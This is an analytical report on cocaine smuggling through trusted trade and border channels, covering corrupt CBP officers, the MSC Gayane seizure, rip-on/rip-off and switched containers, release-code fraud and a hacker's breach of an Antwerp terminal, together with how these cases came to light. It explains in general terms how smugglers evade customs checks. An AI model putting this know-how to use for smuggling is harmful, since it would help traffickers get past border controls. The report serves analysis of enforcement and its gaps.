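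MSC's trade fell more than that notice suggested. In August 2019, its US-bound volume was 5.6 percent lower than a year earlier, compared with an average fall of 0.7 percent for all container lines, according to Panjiva's *MSC Suffers Cocaine Hangover as Handling Falls, Status Reinstated*. Its shipments from Central and South America fell by 38.6 percent. MSC regained its status after CBP finished investigating and prosecutors charged a crew member.

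The suspension was probably not the only cause of the decline, since customers had also read about the seizure and some may have feared for their own cargo. The regional pattern fits both explanations, because South and Central American cargo faced the extra inspections and also came from the region where the crew had taken on the drugs. The figures therefore show how much trade MSC lost over the whole affair, and the share due to losing the certificate can't be separated out.

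The case is also weak evidence that smugglers exploited CTPAT. The cocaine was going to Europe, and the ship was only stopping in the United States. The traffickers recruited in coastal Montenegro, which supplies thousands of crew members to international shipping companies and has powerful smuggling gangs. They may have used MSC because the men they could reach worked there. MSC's CTPAT membership did not stop American officers from examining the cargo. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE, 2019) reports that officers found anomalies in seven containers on board before the ship was unloaded.

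#### How far the responsibility went

The suspension was mild compared with the other consequences MSC faced. CBP seized the ship on July 4, 2019, and released it eight days later, after MSC deposited $10 million and provided a $40 million bond. MSC also promised to disclose what it knew about its employees' crimes. FreightWaves' *Shipping giant MSC faces more fallout from cocaine cases* summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that by December 2022 the US government was seeking penalties of at least $700 million and prosecutors were preparing to seek forfeiture of the ship or much of its value. Talks on a reduced penalty had broken down, and MSC planned to contest the penalty.

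MSC called itself a victim and objected strongly to Bloomberg's claim that a cartel had infiltrated the company, saying that traffickers had subverted a small number of Montenegrin seafarers. William McSwain, the chief federal prosecutor in Philadelphia at the time of the seizure, told Bloomberg that his office "certainly didn't see MSC as a victim in all this." Officials in the United States, Peru and Panama found cocaine on three other MSC ships in 2019, twice on one of them, so the problem went beyond one crew. These finds do not show that managers on land were involved, and the highest-ranking person convicted from the Gayane was its chief mate.

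US prosecutors eventually convicted someone above the crew. In October 2022 they charged Goran Gogic, a former heavyweight boxer from Montenegro, with coordinating cocaine shipments on the Gayane and two other MSC ships. He had allegedly worked with suppliers in Colombia, crew members, and port workers who unloaded the drugs in Europe (Schuler, 2022, *MSC Says Bloomberg Article on MSC Gayane Drug Bust Rehashes Old News*). His trial collapsed in 2025, just before opening statements, when the court learned that someone had offered a juror $100,000 to acquit him.

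On November 18, 2026, Gogic pleaded guilty to conspiring to smuggle 20 tons of cocaine to Europe through US ports on commercial cargo ships. He faces at least ten years in prison, and prosecutors plan to ask for 23 at his sentencing in February, according to ABC News' *Ex-boxer Goran Gogic pleads guilty to drug charge* (2026).

### Border officers who waved cars through

Jesse Clark Garcia and Diego Bonillo were CBP officers at two California crossings, Tecate and Otay Mesa. They used a secret emoji code to tell a Mexican trafficking organization which lanes they would be working and when, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, in *Two CBP Officers Plead Guilty to Allowing Drugs to Enter the U.S* (2025). The traffickers then sent their cars to those lanes, knowing the officers would not inspect them.

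Garcia's plea agreement, as described in FreightWaves' *Ex-CBP officer used emoji code*, shows how much one officer could do alone. CBP let officers swap duties, and Garcia used this to reach lanes outside his assigned schedule. When the system required a check, he sometimes claimed a technical problem prevented it. Prosecutors said he earned at least $10,000 for each vehicle he let through. He admitted letting in at least 477 kilos of cocaine, methamphetamine and fentanyl, and in August 2026 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

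Either trick would have been harder if CBP had required a second person's approval. A supervisor who had to agree to each swap might have noticed that Garcia kept asking for particular lanes. A technician or a second officer could have checked whether the equipment was really broken, or sent the car to a lane with working equipment. A supervisor could also have moved officers between lanes at random during a shift, which would have given the traffickers less time to react.

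Bonillo worked for the traffickers from at least October 2023 until April 2024 and let at least 15 vehicles enter without inspection. He sent them his lane assignments on a second phone that investigators did not initially know about, according to the same office's *Former Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Allowing Drug-Laden Vehicles*. The vehicles carried at least 75 kilos of fentanyl, about five kilos each on average, as well as methamphetamine and heroin. A load that small fits easily in a car, so the traffickers did not need a truck or a trusted-trader lane. The judge sentenced Bonillo to 15 years in prison.

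In one incident, Bonillo had to refer a driver to a second checkpoint for further inspection because the government was revoking the driver's visa over a known tie to someone convicted of drug trafficking. He did not watch to make sure that the car went there, and prosecutors alleged that this was deliberate. The driver was still a fugitive when 10News reported the incident. The visa alert required the referral, but whether the car reached the second checkpoint still depended on Bonillo. If the officers there had also received the alert, they could have noticed that the car was missing.

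Another former CBP officer in the area, Leonard Darnell George, was sentenced to 23 years for taking bribes to let in drugs and unauthorized migrants, according to the same office's *Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Receiving Bribes*. These convictions show that one corrupt officer can be enough to let smugglers through if they use that officer's lane, but there are too few of them to show how common such corruption is.

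### Customs officers in Rotterdam

A customs officer at a large seaport may be most useful to traffickers without going near a container. Saba Kassa and Jacopo Costa studied cocaine smuggling through Rotterdam, Europe's largest port, using court cases, earlier research and five expert interviews. According to a summary of the study in the Basel Institute on Governance's *How corruption helps drug traffickers adapt to strengthened border enforcement* (2025), traffickers' two main problems there are getting the container past screening and then getting the drugs out of the port. Customs officers can help with both because they know the procedures, have access to the computer systems and can use their own judgment.

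An officer who only passes on information can usually do it alone. Traffickers who learn that customs has selected their container can abandon it, losing the drugs but not the people sent to collect them. Some port workers can sell similar information. An officer who marks a container as low-risk or cancels an inspection takes a bigger chance, because the change may leave a record that a colleague could question. This safeguard works only if someone reviews the records and the officer cannot also approve the change.

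Kassa and Costa distinguish between officers who cooperate for money, officers who cooperate under threat, and members of a criminal network who hold customs jobs themselves. They found that payment and coercion are often hard to separate, as they were for the Gayane's crew. Bribes in the court cases they reviewed could reach millions. Network members with customs jobs are harder to detect, since there may be no sudden bribe for investigators to notice.

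Kassa and Costa's most important finding is that better screening makes corrupt officers more valuable. When scanners and other technology make it harder to get a container through undetected, traffickers have more reason to pay or threaten someone who can tell them how to avoid the checks. Drug seizures in Rotterdam rose at first as enforcement improved but have fallen since 2024. Kassa and Costa suggest that traffickers adapted by changing their routes and hiding places. It is unclear from the fall how much of that adaptation involved corruption, because successful corruption and a real decline in smuggling would both reduce seizures. Their argument about incentives is still persuasive, so a port should probably tighten its controls on staff when it buys better scanners.

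### Airport workers who skip the checkpoint

Airport workers need to reach aircraft and baggage all day, and airports have often let them do so without searching them. *The Aviation Insider Threat* (Siao, 2017) explained that most workers in the United States with a badge for secure areas did not go through screening. To get the badge, they had to pass a security threat assessment and a fingerprint-based check for disqualifying crimes in the past ten years. They had to renew it at least every two years. Workers convicted of a disqualifying crime in the meantime were supposed to report it themselves within 24 hours and hand in the badge.

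A badge holder could therefore bypass the passenger checkpoint and help someone else's bag bypass it too. In 2012 a bystander filmed a woman throwing a bag over an airport's perimeter fence to an employee. Investigators found no malicious intent, but the bag had reached the area around the planes unscreened.

Siao's clearest smuggling example is from Johannesburg's O. R. Tambo International Airport, where authorities in 2015 stopped five men with twelve bags containing cash worth about $6 million. One of the men had allegedly smuggled money onto planes every two days for a year. Siao concluded that someone inside the airport must have helped, because twelve bags were more than five passengers could take. But airlines often accept extra baggage for a fee, so the number of bags is not conclusive. The alleged year of regular smuggling is a better reason to suspect an insider, but Siao does not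 identify one or say which check that person bypassed.

The insider is identified in the case of Terry Loewen, although it involved a planned attack instead of smuggling. Loewen was an avionics technician whose badge gave him access to secure areas of the airport in Wichita, Kansas. In 2013 he plotted to use a van loaded with explosives at the airport. An undercover FBI agent helped him put together the bomb, which was fake, and arrested him.

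## Smuggling inside the shipments of honest companies

Traffickers who lack a clean record can hide drugs in the container of a company that has one. The company has usually done nothing wrong and may never find out. Customs sees the same exporter, importer and paperwork as on every earlier shipment.

In the "green lines" that Europol reports, smugglers use shipments that customs rarely inspects and an insider at a company that handles them. eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*, which summarizes an April 2023 report by Europol and the ports of Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg/Bremerhaven, describes the same choice of target. EU ports handle more than 90 million containers a year, and officers can physically inspect only 2 to 10 percent of them. If a gang sent one load a month and every inspection found the drugs, it would lose a load about every ten months at the 10 percent rate and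 about every four years at the 2 percent rate. A gang would therefore pay well to know which companies' containers officers seldom open.

Smugglers can use a company that has no trusted-trader certificate, as the fruit importer in the Algeciras case showed. Customs doesn't disclose how it scores a company, but someone who can see which of the company's containers were scanned over the past year can make a good guess.

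### Rip-on/rip-off

In rip-on/rip-off smuggling, a gang relies on the good record of the exporter and importer named in the shipping documents. An insider with access to a logistics system picks a suitable container and finds the number of its security seal. The gang then opens the container, puts bags of cocaine inside, often just behind the doors, and closes it with a fake seal that has the same number. At the destination, another team has to remove the bags before the importer collects the container or customs takes it away to examine.

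The gang therefore needs help at both ends. The insider at the origin may supply only information, while the one at the destination has to find the container or get the team to it. The exporter and importer can remain unaware, though the importer may learn of the drugs if the team arrives too late. The World Customs Organization found that gangs put drugs into containers on the road to the port, in the terminals where ships load or change cargo, and on board, as the crew of the MSC Gayane did.

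A truck driver can give a gang enough time to replace part of the cargo. In April 2024, Ecuadorian authorities found 2.5 tonnes of cocaine in banana boxes that a truck had just brought to the port of Guayaquil. The truck had stopped for two hours at a service station, where a gang probably made the swap. Five months later, a driver in Hamburg was told to take a container of Ecuadorian bananas to a testing facility but went to a warehouse instead. He intended to replace 2.1 tonnes of cocaine with bananas so that the testers would find only fruit. An Ecuadorian driver told the BBC that drivers who refuse to help can "leave the job or end up dead."

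An insider at the destination may need to do very little. In *ECLI:NL:RBROT:2023:11263* (2023), the Rotterdam District Court considered a port employee who had marked a container's position on a photo and left his cordless screwdriver beside the container so that others could remove its inspection hatch. He said he did not know the people who had asked him. The court reasoned that an experienced employee knew why strangers want to get into containers in Rotterdam.

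Gangs can also use an honest company's container without touching its cargo. They can hide contraband behind the rear panels of refrigerated containers, in spaces that hold up to about 60 kilos. A technician or thief can reach these spaces from outside without opening the doors or copying a seal. The gang can wait to retrieve the contraband until the importer has unloaded the container and sent it to a yard for empties, where security is often poor. By then the shipment has cleared customs and the importer has no reason to think about the container.

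Sometimes a container is hired again before the gang can retrieve its drugs. In 2024, authorities in Australasia found 66 kilos of cocaine under the floor of a refrigerated container. The gang was supposed to remove the drugs after the container's previous voyage, from Ecuador to Hungary, but someone hired it for another export first. A company with no connection to Ecuador can therefore end up shipping cocaine that a gang hid while someone else was using the container.

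### Switched and cloned containers

Containers from Ecuador or Colombia attract customs' attention in Europe even when their owners are honest. Gangs sometimes get around this by moving the drugs at a port into a container from a country that worries customs less, which the World Customs Organization calls a switch rip. Customs then goes by the record of the second container, whose owner may never have traded with South America. Both owners can be unaware of the drugs.

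A switch takes more insiders than an ordinary rip-on/rip-off job. Several port workers must place the two containers close together in a quiet part of the terminal, open both and move the load. In December 2024, authorities at Caucedo in the Dominican Republic noticed an odd container movement after a tip and caught people moving 9.6 tonnes of cocaine from a container of Guatemalan bananas into one bound for Belgium.

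That was one of only 15 switches recorded worldwide in 2023 and 2024. Twelve of the others were in Antwerp and two in Rotterdam. The method may be rare because it needs so many accomplices, but investigators could also be missing some switches. If they find cocaine in the second container after the first has left, they may well record it as an ordinary rip-on/rip-off case.

Smugglers who clone a container copy its identity instead of using the container itself. Port systems look up a container by the registration number painted on its side. If a gang paints one container's number on another, both match the same record. The gang could then send a clean copy to inspection while the loaded original leaves the port, or drive a loaded copy out using the clearance of an honest company's container.

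To do this, the gang needs someone who knows which number customs expects and when, and a driver or terminal worker who can keep the two containers apart. The company whose number the gang copied may know nothing about it, because its own container can arrive on time with the seal intact. The World Customs Organization's breakdown of seizures has no category for clones, so its figures don't show how common they are.

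### Release codes

The shipping company issues a release code for a container once the transport has been paid for. A driver who gives the right code at the terminal, along with other documents, can take the container away. A gang with the code can send its own driver, who pretends to work for the transport company that the importer hired. The gang exploits both the importer's right to collect the container and the clean record that got it past customs.

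In 2018, Rotterdam authorities noticed a rise in reports of containers that had disappeared or turned up at the wrong address. *Inside Job*, an investigation by OCCRP, a network of journalists who cover organised crime, explains that gangs had started getting the codes used to collect containers from corrupt employees or by hacking. Before that, they often had to send people into the port to break open containers, some of whom hid inside another container for days until the drugs arrived.

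With a code, the gang may need only one corrupt employee and a truck driver. At some shipping companies, up to 10,000 people could see the codes, and criminals paid between €20,000 and €300,000 for one. Jan Janse, chief of Rotterdam's seaport police, said recruiters approach workers repeatedly, even while they are shopping, and sometimes mention where their children go to school.

The importer and the real transport company find out when their driver arrives and the container is gone. They may never find out if the gang's driver unloads the drugs and then delivers the container to the importer. Europol therefore thinks many cases go unreported.

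European police believe that smugglers have used release-code fraud to move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Rotterdam and Antwerp since 2018, or about 40 tonnes a year over the five years to 2023. Officers seized nearly 160 tonnes at the two ports in 2022. Experts told Europol that this was less than a third of what came in, which implies a total of more than 480 tonnes. The known code fraud would then account for less than a tenth of the traffic in a year like 2022, but the true share could be much higher because the 200 tonnes is a minimum.

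In a pilot in Rotterdam, one shipping company limited access to its codes, and fraud cases fell sharply. The company could do this without identifying corrupt employees, because most of those who lost access had probably never needed it. The fall doesn't show how much cocaine the measure kept out, since gangs could have switched to other shipping companies or methods. The few employees who still have access may also face larger bribes and more threats, much as better scanners made corrupt customs officers more valuable to gangs.

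### The hacker and the plant importer

Davy de Valk, a Dutch hacker, sold smugglers the names of honest companies whose shipments they could use and a way to collect the containers. OCCRP reconstructed his business from court records and messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted chat service that police had broken into. He tracked how often regular importers' containers were scanned in Rotterdam and recommended companies whose containers rarely were. "You get a company that doesn't go through scan," he wrote to a client. For €500,000 he would also cancel the real pick-up and forge a transport order so that the client's own driver could fetch the container.

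One of the companies he suggested was Vinkaplant, a Dutch importer and exporter of tropical plants with fields in Costa Rica. He pointed out that its containers were easy to load because the plants did not fill them. Nobody has accused Vinkaplant of wrongdoing.

On February 14, 2020, police in the Costa Rican port of Limón found 3.8 tonnes of cocaine in a container of ornamental plants bound for Vinkaplant. A routine check had shown that the container's weight did not match the declared figure. The load was almost eight times the average for a rip-on/rip-off seizure, so the difference would have been hard to miss. The check took place before the gang could benefit from Vinkaplant's good record at the scanners in Rotterdam.

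#### The USB stick in Antwerp

In September 2020, de Valk targeted a container terminal in Antwerp. An office clerk there told Belgian police that someone had offered her €10,000 to put a USB stick into a computer at work. The stick installed a program that let de Valk use the computer remotely. A Belgian court later convicted the clerk. Her fee was half the lowest price criminals paid for a single release code, and it bought at least seven months of access.

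*Dutch court convicts hacker who exploited port networks for drug trafficking* (Paganini, 2026) quotes forensic evidence suggesting that De Valk did not have the "total control" he boasted of in his messages. His many attempts to gain administrator rights had probably failed, but he had opened the terminal's container management program numerous times. According to the security firm that examined the attack, this program would have let him look up containers and generate release codes. He could therefore do a lot with the clerk's ordinary access, just as someone with a stolen cloud account can do whatever its owner can.

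A British security consultant who reviewed the attack for OCCRP called it low-skilled and "noisy", and said it would have set off many alerts if the terminal had been set up to detect such activity. The intruder read the program's manual at four in the morning, and the terminal's systems still treated him as a member of staff.

#### What the courts decided

A Dutch court sentenced de Valk to ten years in prison in 2022. He had claimed he was researching a video game about the drug trade and had sold his clients only bad information, which the court called "completely implausible."

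In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reduced the sentence to seven years, partly because the appeal had taken so long, according to The Record's *Dutch court sentences hacker who used port systems to smuggle cocaine*. Reports on the appeal do not name the defendant, but the details of the hack and the original sentence match de Valk's case. The court convicted him of the Antwerp hack and of attempted extortion, for demanding €1.2 million from the relatives of someone involved in a dispute over missing cocaine. It also convicted him of helping to import 210 kilos of cocaine in a container of wine, for which he had helped make fake emails and transport orders. He has appealed again.

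CyberMaterial reported that the court acquitted him over another shipment, of 5,000 kilos. This was probably the Costa Rican one, since the police there found 5,048 packages, most of them cocaine. If so, no conviction now stands against him for the plant shipment. His messages are still good evidence that traffickers could choose a company by how rarely customs scanned it. The judges rejected his argument that the Sky ECC messages were inadmissible, and he had little reason to advertise that scans were rare unless his clients cared about it.

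### How often insiders are involved

The largest attempt to measure the role of insiders is the World Customs Organization's 2025 study of more than 2,600 maritime drug seizures in 2023 and 2024. The seizures came to 1,347 tonnes, 97 percent of it cocaine. The organization judged that someone working in the supply chain was involved in about 68 percent of the seizures, and those seizures made up 41 percent of the weight.

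| Method | Seizures | Total weight | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rip-on/rip-off | 767 | 378.4 tonnes | 493 kg |
| Hidden in the container's structure | 752 | 66.4 tonnes | 88 kg |
| Dropped at sea for smaller boats | 108 | 71.5 tonnes | 662 kg |
| Attached to a ship's hull under water | 76 | 12.2 tonnes | 161 kg |

The share by weight is lower because many of the insider cases were small loads in container walls. The excluded seizures averaged more than 900 kilos. Most were drugs packed among a container's declared goods or found on fishing vessels and other small craft.

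In most of these cases, the researchers had no identified insider. They worked from customs records and news reports, and largely inferred an insider's involvement from how the gang had hidden the drugs. A bag of cocaine behind the doors of an honest importer's container suggests that somebody supplied the container's details and seal number. The inference is weaker for drugs hidden in the rear panels of refrigerated containers, which account for about a third of the insider cases. According to the study, criminals often have an insider's help in reaching those panels, which implies that they sometimes manage without it. If a quarter of the rear-panel cases involved no insider, the share of seizures with an insider would fall from 68 to 62 percent.

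The study may also have missed insiders, because it left out the 169 loads found inside banana boxes. If all of them were rip-on/rip-off jobs, insiders would have been involved in 74 percent of the seizures and 58 percent of the weight. The 41 percent figure is much less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on how the researchers classified a fairly small number of very large loads.

The data are best for Europe. North America is underrepresented, partly because few reports of individual seizures there are public and partly because many drugs reach the United States by land or in small boats. Of the 1,519 container cases linked to insiders, 1,077 were bound for Western Europe and only 13 for North America. The researchers suspected that more rip-on/rip-off smuggling goes through US ports than these figures suggest, after Ecuadorian authorities found 1.5 tonnes in a single US-bound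 banana container in May 2024. The study therefore gives little indication of how often smugglers use the containers of CTPAT members.

### Smaller loads and smaller ports

Cocaine seizures in Antwerp fell from a record 116 tonnes in 2023 to about 44 tonnes in 2024, and those in Dutch seaports from 57 to 38 tonnes. Cocaine was no scarcer or more expensive in Europe in 2024. The World Customs Organization explains this as a "waterbed effect", in which pressure on one route pushes smuggling to another. Its figures for containers cover Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom:

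| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the seven countries | 439 | 473 |
| Cocaine seized there | 311 tonnes | 206 tonnes |
| Average load | 709 kg | 436 kg |
| Cocaine seized in Latin America on its way to them | 150 tonnes | 194 tonnes |

Officers in the seven countries made more seizures in 2024 but found a third less cocaine. Latin American authorities stopped more of the cocaine before it left, which explains part of the fall without displacement. The total including their seizures fell by only 13 percent.

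Loads shrank most in the most closely watched ports. The average load in insider cases bound for Belgium dropped from nearly 900 kilos in January 2023 to about 200 in December 2024, and for the Netherlands from over 400 to 100. If customs opens one container in 20, a gang loses 5 percent of its drugs on average whether it puts a tonne in one container or splits it among 20. But splitting the load removes the risk of losing the whole tonne at once, and the gang can treat the occasional loss of 50 kilos as a business cost. However, it has to get into 20 containers and empty them again, so a larger number of honest companies end up carrying its drugs.

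In Spain, by contrast, the average load doubled over the same two years, from about 350 to 700 kilos. Gangs there may have expected to get large loads through, or may have had better insiders, but the seizure figures cannot show which.

Some evidence suggests that traffickers are moving to smaller ports. Marsaxlokk in Malta had one seizure from a container's structure in 2023, of 40 kilos, and 13 in 2024, along with seven rip-on/rip-off cases. Rip-on/rip-off seizures at Le Havre rose from four to ten, and the weight of cocaine found in containers across France doubled. In March 2025, French authorities found ten tonnes at the smaller port of Dunkirk. Some of these increases may have come from customs officers searching harder rather than from gangs changing their routes. eucrim notes a concern that an EU plan to connect 328 ports to its main transport network could make secondary ports more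 attractive to traffickers.

The large loads soon came back. In the first three quarters of 2024, authorities seized 12.5 tonnes of cocaine from among the cargo in containers of Ecuadorian bananas bound for Spain. In the last quarter, they seized more than 19 tonnes. Seizures from the same kind of shipment to the Netherlands rose from 1.7 tonnes in the first nine months to 4.2 tonnes in the last three. The World Customs Organization thinks tighter checks at the main European ports in late 2023 probably caused the earlier drop, but only had a short-lived effect.

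## How the abuse came to light

Seizure figures include only the smuggling that somebody noticed, so they depend on who was looking and what evidence the smuggling left. A dog can smell marijuana in a trailer, but if a port worker sells a gang the name of a rarely scanned importer, the only trace may be a message on a phone or an entry in a computer log.

### Checks on trusted traffic

On November 16, 2007, a driver enrolled in FAST was waiting in the FAST lane at Calexico, California, with a truckload declared as flat-screen televisions. A drug dog alerted to the truck before it reached the booth. A gamma-ray machine then showed anomalies in the load, and several large packages fell out when officers opened the doors. The trailer held 8.85 tons of marijuana in 1,019 packages, the largest marijuana load ever found at Calexico, according to SecurityInfoWatch (2007).

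The dog reached the truck before the booth officer could decide whether to wave it through, so the driver's status could not yet have reduced scrutiny. Anyone who opened the doors would have found the marijuana, which suggests the gang was fairly confident that nobody would open them. This is better evidence than most that smugglers chose a lane for its light inspection, although a gang that could absorb the loss might have taken the same risk in an ordinary lane.

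On October 4, 2023, an officer at Pharr, Texas, sent a truck carrying marble sinks to secondary inspection. Using an imaging machine and dogs, officers found a much smaller load, 19 pounds of cocaine in eight packages. The driver was in FAST and the companies in the supply chain were CTPAT members, as Worthen reported for the trade site The Trucker. Overdrive's *'Trusted' driver busted with $235,000 in cocaine at border* (2023) adds that the cocaine was in the tractor. Seals and packing controls protect the trailer, so they would not have stopped anyone from putting cocaine in the tractor. The location points to the driver, or someone else with access to the vehicle, more than to the companies that made or bought the sinks. Federal agents arrested the driver and opened a criminal investigation.

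The port director, Carlos Rodriguez, credited "accountability testing" of trusted traders, which suggests that officers search some of these trucks without suspicion. Neither report includes the officer's reason for picking this truck. An agency acting on a tip would have good reason not to disclose it, so some discoveries that agencies attribute to routine checks may have come from informants.

More recent cases involve lanes for travelers. The Secure Electronic Network for Travelers Rapid Inspection (SENTRI) lets people who have passed a background check and an interview cross the border faster, according to California Insider. In April 2026, officers at San Ysidro, California, sent a SENTRI member's Honda Civic to secondary inspection. Imaging showed anomalies in the doors, a dog alerted, and officers found 60 pounds of cocaine, according to the CBP release in World Border Congress' *Trust,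 but verify*. Hoodline (2026) reported that they found more than 74 pounds in another trusted traveler's vehicle that same month, and that officers at nearby Otay Mesa had found about 41 pounds in a SENTRI member's vehicle in March.

The previous November, San Ysidro officers had found 101 pounds of fentanyl in a pickup whose driver also had trusted traveler status, according to World Border Congress' *US CBP San Diego ports seize nearly 33,000 pounds of dangerous narcotics*. The fentanyl made up about 0.3 percent of the nearly 33,000 pounds seized in the last three months of 2025. Four finds in about five months show that smugglers use trusted travelers, but judging whether such travelers are riskier than other drivers would require knowing how many of each group officers searched.

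### Odd weights and nervous drivers

Sometimes an officer has no plan to search a trusted truck until something looks wrong. At Nogales, Arizona, an officer in the booth noticed that a FAST driver was acting nervous. A scan and a search uncovered more than a ton of marijuana between pallets of tomatoes, according to FreightWaves' *FAST driver caught with large drug shipment*. Officers can detect drugs this way only if the driver knows about them and shows it, and a driver who has made the same trip many times may look calm.

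The weight check that exposed the cocaine among ornamental plants in Costa Rica depended on the size of the load, not on anyone's nerves. The average load hidden in the rear walls of refrigerated containers, the most common hiding place within a container's structure, is 52 kilos, according to the World Customs Organization. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of 20 tonnes of fruit. A gang that swaps boxes of bananas for replicas with cocaine inside can keep even a large load close to the declared weight.

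Gangs also learn where officers look. Seizures from rear walls fell from 108 in the second quarter of 2023 to 40 in the fourth. In early 2024, as seizures rose again, gangs began chaining packages together and hanging them deeper in the wall, beyond the space directly behind the outer panels. Any drugs that officers miss there will not appear in the seizure figures.

### Finds by warehouse staff and ships' crews

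In 2023 and 2024, nine banana shipments reached European businesses with cocaine still inside because gangs had failed to retrieve it. Staff at ripening and distribution warehouses, wholesalers and shops found the drugs and told the authorities. The nine loads totalled 3.6 tonnes, an average of about 400 kilos each. The World Customs Organization cites a report of 247 kilos found among bananas at Colmar, in eastern France. Some of the boxes also held GPS trackers, which gangs use to follow and find a load.

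Customs had missed all nine loads, and smuggling that customs misses normally goes uncounted, but these finds aren't enough to estimate how many loads got through in total. Nine failures would imply about 90 loads if gangs fail to retrieve one in ten, and about 900 if they fail to retrieve one in a hundred. Nobody has published the failure rate. Some staff who found drugs may also have been too frightened to report them, or tempted to keep them, and staff would be unlikely to report a load if the smugglers owned the business, as in the Machala case.

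Ships' crews can raise the alarm too. In November 2023, Hong Kong authorities arrested two men who planned to stow away on a ship carrying marshmallows from Mexico to Jordan. Crew members had reportedly noticed something odd and alerted the authorities. One of the ship's containers held 318 kilos of cocaine, in waterproof bags attached to life jackets and buoys. The men were supposed to guard the bags and jump into the sea with them near Jordan, where a smaller boat would pick them up. On the MSC Gayane, the second-in-command was part of the conspiracy, so a suspicious sailor might have reported it to a conspirator.

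### Tips and decrypted phones

Intelligence can lead police to a network before anyone opens a container, as it did in the Machala and Caucedo cases. It can also lead them to an insider who never touches the drugs. Police rarely explain how they got it, because that could endanger an informant or end a wiretap.

Police in Rotterdam caught a port worker at a computer while he was arranging the handling of a container with 363 kilos of cocaine inside, according to NL Times' *Port worker gets 6 years for cocaine trafficking* (2019). Smugglers had bribed him to help move drugs into containers that customs had already released and was unlikely to check again. The court found that he had taken part in three shipments totaling 1,150 kilos and had abused a position of trust that was well paid precisely to prevent corruption.

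Decrypted phones can reveal what a seizure does not, as in the case of Davy de Valk, the hacker who sold traffickers the names of rarely scanned importers. The cocaine seizure in Costa Rica did not reveal who had chosen the plant importer's container, and Dutch police learned of de Valk's part only after they broke into Sky ECC. In one message, cited in the original verdict, he sent his clients an image of a transport order and told them where on it to find the release code, according to OCCRP. In the wine case, he told accomplices how to register the container in Portbase, the system that manages container movements in Dutch ports, according to The Record.

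Messages between criminals need checking, because people who sell illegal services exaggerate. For the Antwerp hack, the court also had a forensic report, which shows that someone ran the malicious file on the clerk's computer at 3:20 p.m. on September 18, 2020. In the chat, de Valk announced that he had access and posted a screenshot, and another member replied with a photo of the USB stick in the terminal's computer. The report and the messages describe the same event, so de Valk's claim that he sold his clients only bad information is hard to believe.

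Decrypted phone messages reveal deals that no scanner could find, but only among people who used a service that police broke into. One such service was Sky ECC, which authorities shut down in early 2021. A port worker who took a bribe in person, or over another service, would not appear in those messages.

### Reviewing old records

Investigators can uncover abuse long after the drugs are gone if records were kept. Forensic investigators later used the Antwerp terminal's logs to work out that the hacker had looked up which staff were absent and had placed 961 suspicious files on the system within 14 hours.

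Old records can also connect seizures that look unrelated. In September 2023, Spanish police and the tax agency identified a Balkan network behind seven loads totaling more than 1.7 tonnes, hidden in the structure of containers carrying Ecuadorian bananas. The network first hid small loads in the engine compartments, then 200 kilos under a floor, and later 550 kilos in the beams beneath a container. The World Customs Organization infers that the network probably had insiders at a yard for empty containers in Ecuador who could control where each container went next. One seizure would have been weak evidence of insiders, because an intruder who got into the yard once could also have hidden a load. CTPAT's log of security incidents might reveal similar patterns among certified companies.

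### What the original vetting could have caught

The table compares nine of the main cases by the first publicly known signal. Police may have had earlier information in some of them.

| Case | Trust used | First known signal | Could the original vetting have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calexico, 2007 | FAST driver and lane | Dog alert in the queue | Only if the driver already had a record or known links to smugglers |
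| Pharr, 2023 | FAST driver, CTPAT companies | Officer's referral to secondary inspection | Same as Calexico; checks on the companies would probably not have helped |
| San Ysidro, April 2026 | SENTRI membership | Officer's referral to secondary inspection | Only if the member already had a record or known links to smugglers |
| MSC Gayane, 2019 | Officers' and crew members' jobs | Anomalies in seven containers | Unlikely, since traffickers recruited half of the group on board |
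| Machala exporter, 2023 | Large, regular fruit trade | Intelligence about the network | Possibly, by finding out who controlled the companies |
| Algeciras fruit importer, 2024 | Long import history | Ecuadorian police profile of the shipment | Yes for the exporter, which had a trafficking record; unclear for the importer |
| Caucedo switch, 2024 | Container from a lower-risk origin | Tip and an odd container movement | No, if the cargo's owners were honest |
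| Costa Rican plants, 2020 | Importer that customs rarely scanned | Weight that did not match | No; nobody has accused the importer |
| Rotterdam port worker, sentenced 2019 | Job at a port company | Police caught him at a computer | Only if he was already working for smugglers when hired |

In most of these cases, even perfect vetting might have found nothing, because the smugglers used an honest company or may have recruited the insider after the background check. The clearest exception is the exporter in the Algeciras case, where the official records helped police stop the shipment.

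Every smuggler caught in a trusted lane has passed the vetting, however good it is, so critics can't show that vetting fails just by pointing to the drugs officers keep finding on people who passed it. Suppose 100 traffickers apply to a program, officials turn away 90, and officers later catch five of the ten who got in. In a second program, 100 traffickers also apply, but officials turn away only ten, and officers catch five of the 90 who got in. The public sees five smugglers with valid certificates in each program, though the first kept out nine times as many traffickers.

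Data on refusals could distinguish the two programs, but refusals leave little public trace. A refused application leads to no drug seizure and usually no arrest. Some traffickers may not apply because they expect a check to expose them. Refusal figures could also include companies that failed because of poor locks or incomplete paperwork. A trafficker who is refused can still bribe a driver at a company that was accepted.

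Direct tests of the vetting are better evidence of its flaws than seizures are. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that five of the 11 carriers visited fell short of CTPAT's minimum criteria, which shows that CBP certified companies it should have rejected. The Calexico seizure is weaker evidence because nothing in the public account suggests that CBP missed a warning about the driver.

### The cases that stay hidden

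When officers find a load of drugs, they can weigh it, photograph it and arrest the driver. An insider who passes on a scanning history may leave no evidence at the border, and if the shipment gets through, nobody has a reason to look for the insider. Known cases therefore probably underrepresent office workers relative to drivers.

Even physical evidence exposes smuggling only if someone can get to it. Divers sometimes attach cocaine to ships' hulls under water, and officers worldwide seized 12.2 tonnes of drugs from hulls in 2023 and 2024. Yet one Belgian fugitive, caught in Colombia in March 2025, had allegedly been using this method to send 270 to 300 kilos to Europe every week. At that rate he would have moved at least 14 tonnes in a year, more than the total seized from hulls in those two years. When drugs were dropped at sea, members of the public found them on coasts in 50 of the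 108 known events. Most of these finds came after a gang had failed to collect its load, and a successful drop leaves no drugs on the coast to find.

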